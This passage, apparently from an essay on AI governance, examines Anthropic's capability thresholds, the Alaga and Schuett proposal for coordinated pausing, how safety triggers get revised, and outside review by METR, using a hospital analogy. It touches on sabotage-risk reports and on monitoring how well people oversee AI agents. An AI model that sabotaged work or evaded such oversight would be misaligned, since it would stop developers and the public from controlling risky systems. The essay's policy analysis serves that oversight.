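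Two of the policy's firmer rules depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning that it crosses this threshold. Under the first, if a Risk Report covers such a model and has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full report and publish a commentary. It is unclear whether any existing model counts, because the finding rests on future models and the overall pace. The second rule applies if Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will seldom have that evidence because its rivals are so close behind.

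### Pausing together

A threshold that binds one company leaves the others free to continue. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme in five steps to deal with this:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar ones. It restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
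3. Other developers receive a warning and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, ideally under a third party's supervision.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

One proposal is to make it harder to resume than to continue, perhaps by requiring a more demanding and varied set of tests. Otherwise a model close to the threshold could stop and start repeatedly after trivial changes.

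The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between developers, an auditor they all hire, or law. Alaga and Schuett favour public pressure least and consider it the weakest version. They find the shared auditor particularly promising, because one organisation would apply the same tests to everyone, pass on warnings and decide when work may resume. Developers might refuse to give the auditor that much power, since a pause could cost billions of dollars. A pact between competitors to stop work could also break antitrust law, although governments have granted exemptions in other industries.

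A shared trigger makes false alarms more harmful. If five developers each have a 5 percent chance of failing a test by mistake, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will do so and stop all five. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold for this reason, but they also consider it crucial not to miss a dangerous model, and they leave open how to balance the two. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but it is hard to decide what counts as sufficiently dangerous. Having several auditors use different tests also creates a strategic problem, because a developer that has fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up.

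Anthropic's finding in November would have been difficult for any version of the scheme to handle. METR, the obvious candidate for a shared auditor, judged that a threshold may have been crossed but that the risk was low. It would have had to turn that judgement into a decision binding on every developer. With no scheme in force, the finding appeared in a document for investors and placed no obligation on anyone else.

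### Moving the line

The main weakness of every trigger is that the parties can change it when they reach it. The largest change was Anthropic's rewrite of its whole policy in February, but a smaller one in May shows the problem better. Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic stated in its August Risk Report that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. In its log, Anthropic wrote that it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern".

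That may be true, because "significantly help" is vague enough that a good textbook might qualify. But outsiders couldn't distinguish an honest correction from a convenient one. Parties to a provisional agreement are supposed to change their minds, so a rule against all revision would defeat the purpose of the cycle, but they need a way to tell whether a revision reflects learning or backsliding.

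Suppose the hospital's doctors propose raising the trigger from three bad renewals to six because the pharmacist now rechecks half of all renewals instead of a quarter. The pharmacist would find twice as many bad renewals from an equally good agent, so the new trigger keeps the standard where it was. If the doctors propose six to avoid an awkward meeting in March, they are backsliding. A useful test is whether they would have made the same change if it had set off the trigger sooner. A reason based on the agent's danger is more likely to pass this test than one based on the inconvenience of stopping.

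By this test, some of Anthropic's revisions look better than others. In 2024 it completed a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It argued that rushing makes tests worse, which is a safety reason, but a three-day delay hardly justified another three months. In April 2026 it clarified that the AI research threshold refers to the pace of progress, not to researchers' productivity. That fits the original wording, but the company would have been far past the threshold on the productivity reading. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work perhaps tenfold to double the overall pace, and reports that Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

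In a more encouraging example from February, Anthropic had found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold. It had already promised to write a report on the danger of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it judged that the model had crossed the threshold. Its staff could have argued indefinitely about whether a model had crossed the threshold, but it was easier to decide whether the model was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

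The direction of a series of revisions is also evidence of whether they reflect honest learning. If honest learning were equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, the probability of five loosenings in a row would be 1 in 32. The real probability is higher, because people who know little sensibly begin with strict limits and relax them as they learn. But if every revision permits what a company wants to do next, the company should expect outsiders to conclude that it is changing the rules to suit itself.

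When the parties set the threshold, before anyone knows who will want to move it, they should write down why they chose that number and what evidence would justify another. They should also agree that a looser threshold applies only from the next round, so that a trigger they have already reached still counts. Anthropic's policy includes some of this protection. The company promises to try not to make its safety goals less ambitious merely because it has failed to meet them, and it keeps an archive of old goals for comparison. However, a new version of the policy can take effect on the day it is published. Sixty days' notice of any loosening would give employees and outside experts time to object.

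Outside review can expose a bad reason that everyone inside has come to accept. After criticising the February 2026 report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR is reasonably independent, since it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that AI companies have given it free access to their models. In November it could state its conclusions but not most of its best evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators working inside the company also monitor how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. If evaluators can publish these figures without the company's approval, a revised threshold will be much easier to judge.

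Written reasons and reviewers don't help if the parties keep talking while the agent keeps working. The parties need a default for when they can't agree, and after a serious trigger that default should usually be to stop the agent. The hospital's group could decide that the clinic goes back to paper if the group hasn't reached a new agreement within five working days. Without such a rule, the doctors who like the agent could keep it running by missing the meeting. Stopping the agent has drawbacks too, so the clinic would need enough staff on hand to renew the tablets.

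Amodei has the opposite default. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which leaves the burden of proof with those who want to stop. A company that fears losing ground to careless rivals will not accept a rule that halts all its work whenever its managers disagree, but it might accept one that covers a single step. Lotz reports that Anthropic is already willing to postpone its next pretraining further. It could make postponement the default by publishing the conditions that must be met before the training starts in January and keeping it on hold until an outside evaluator confirms that they have been met.
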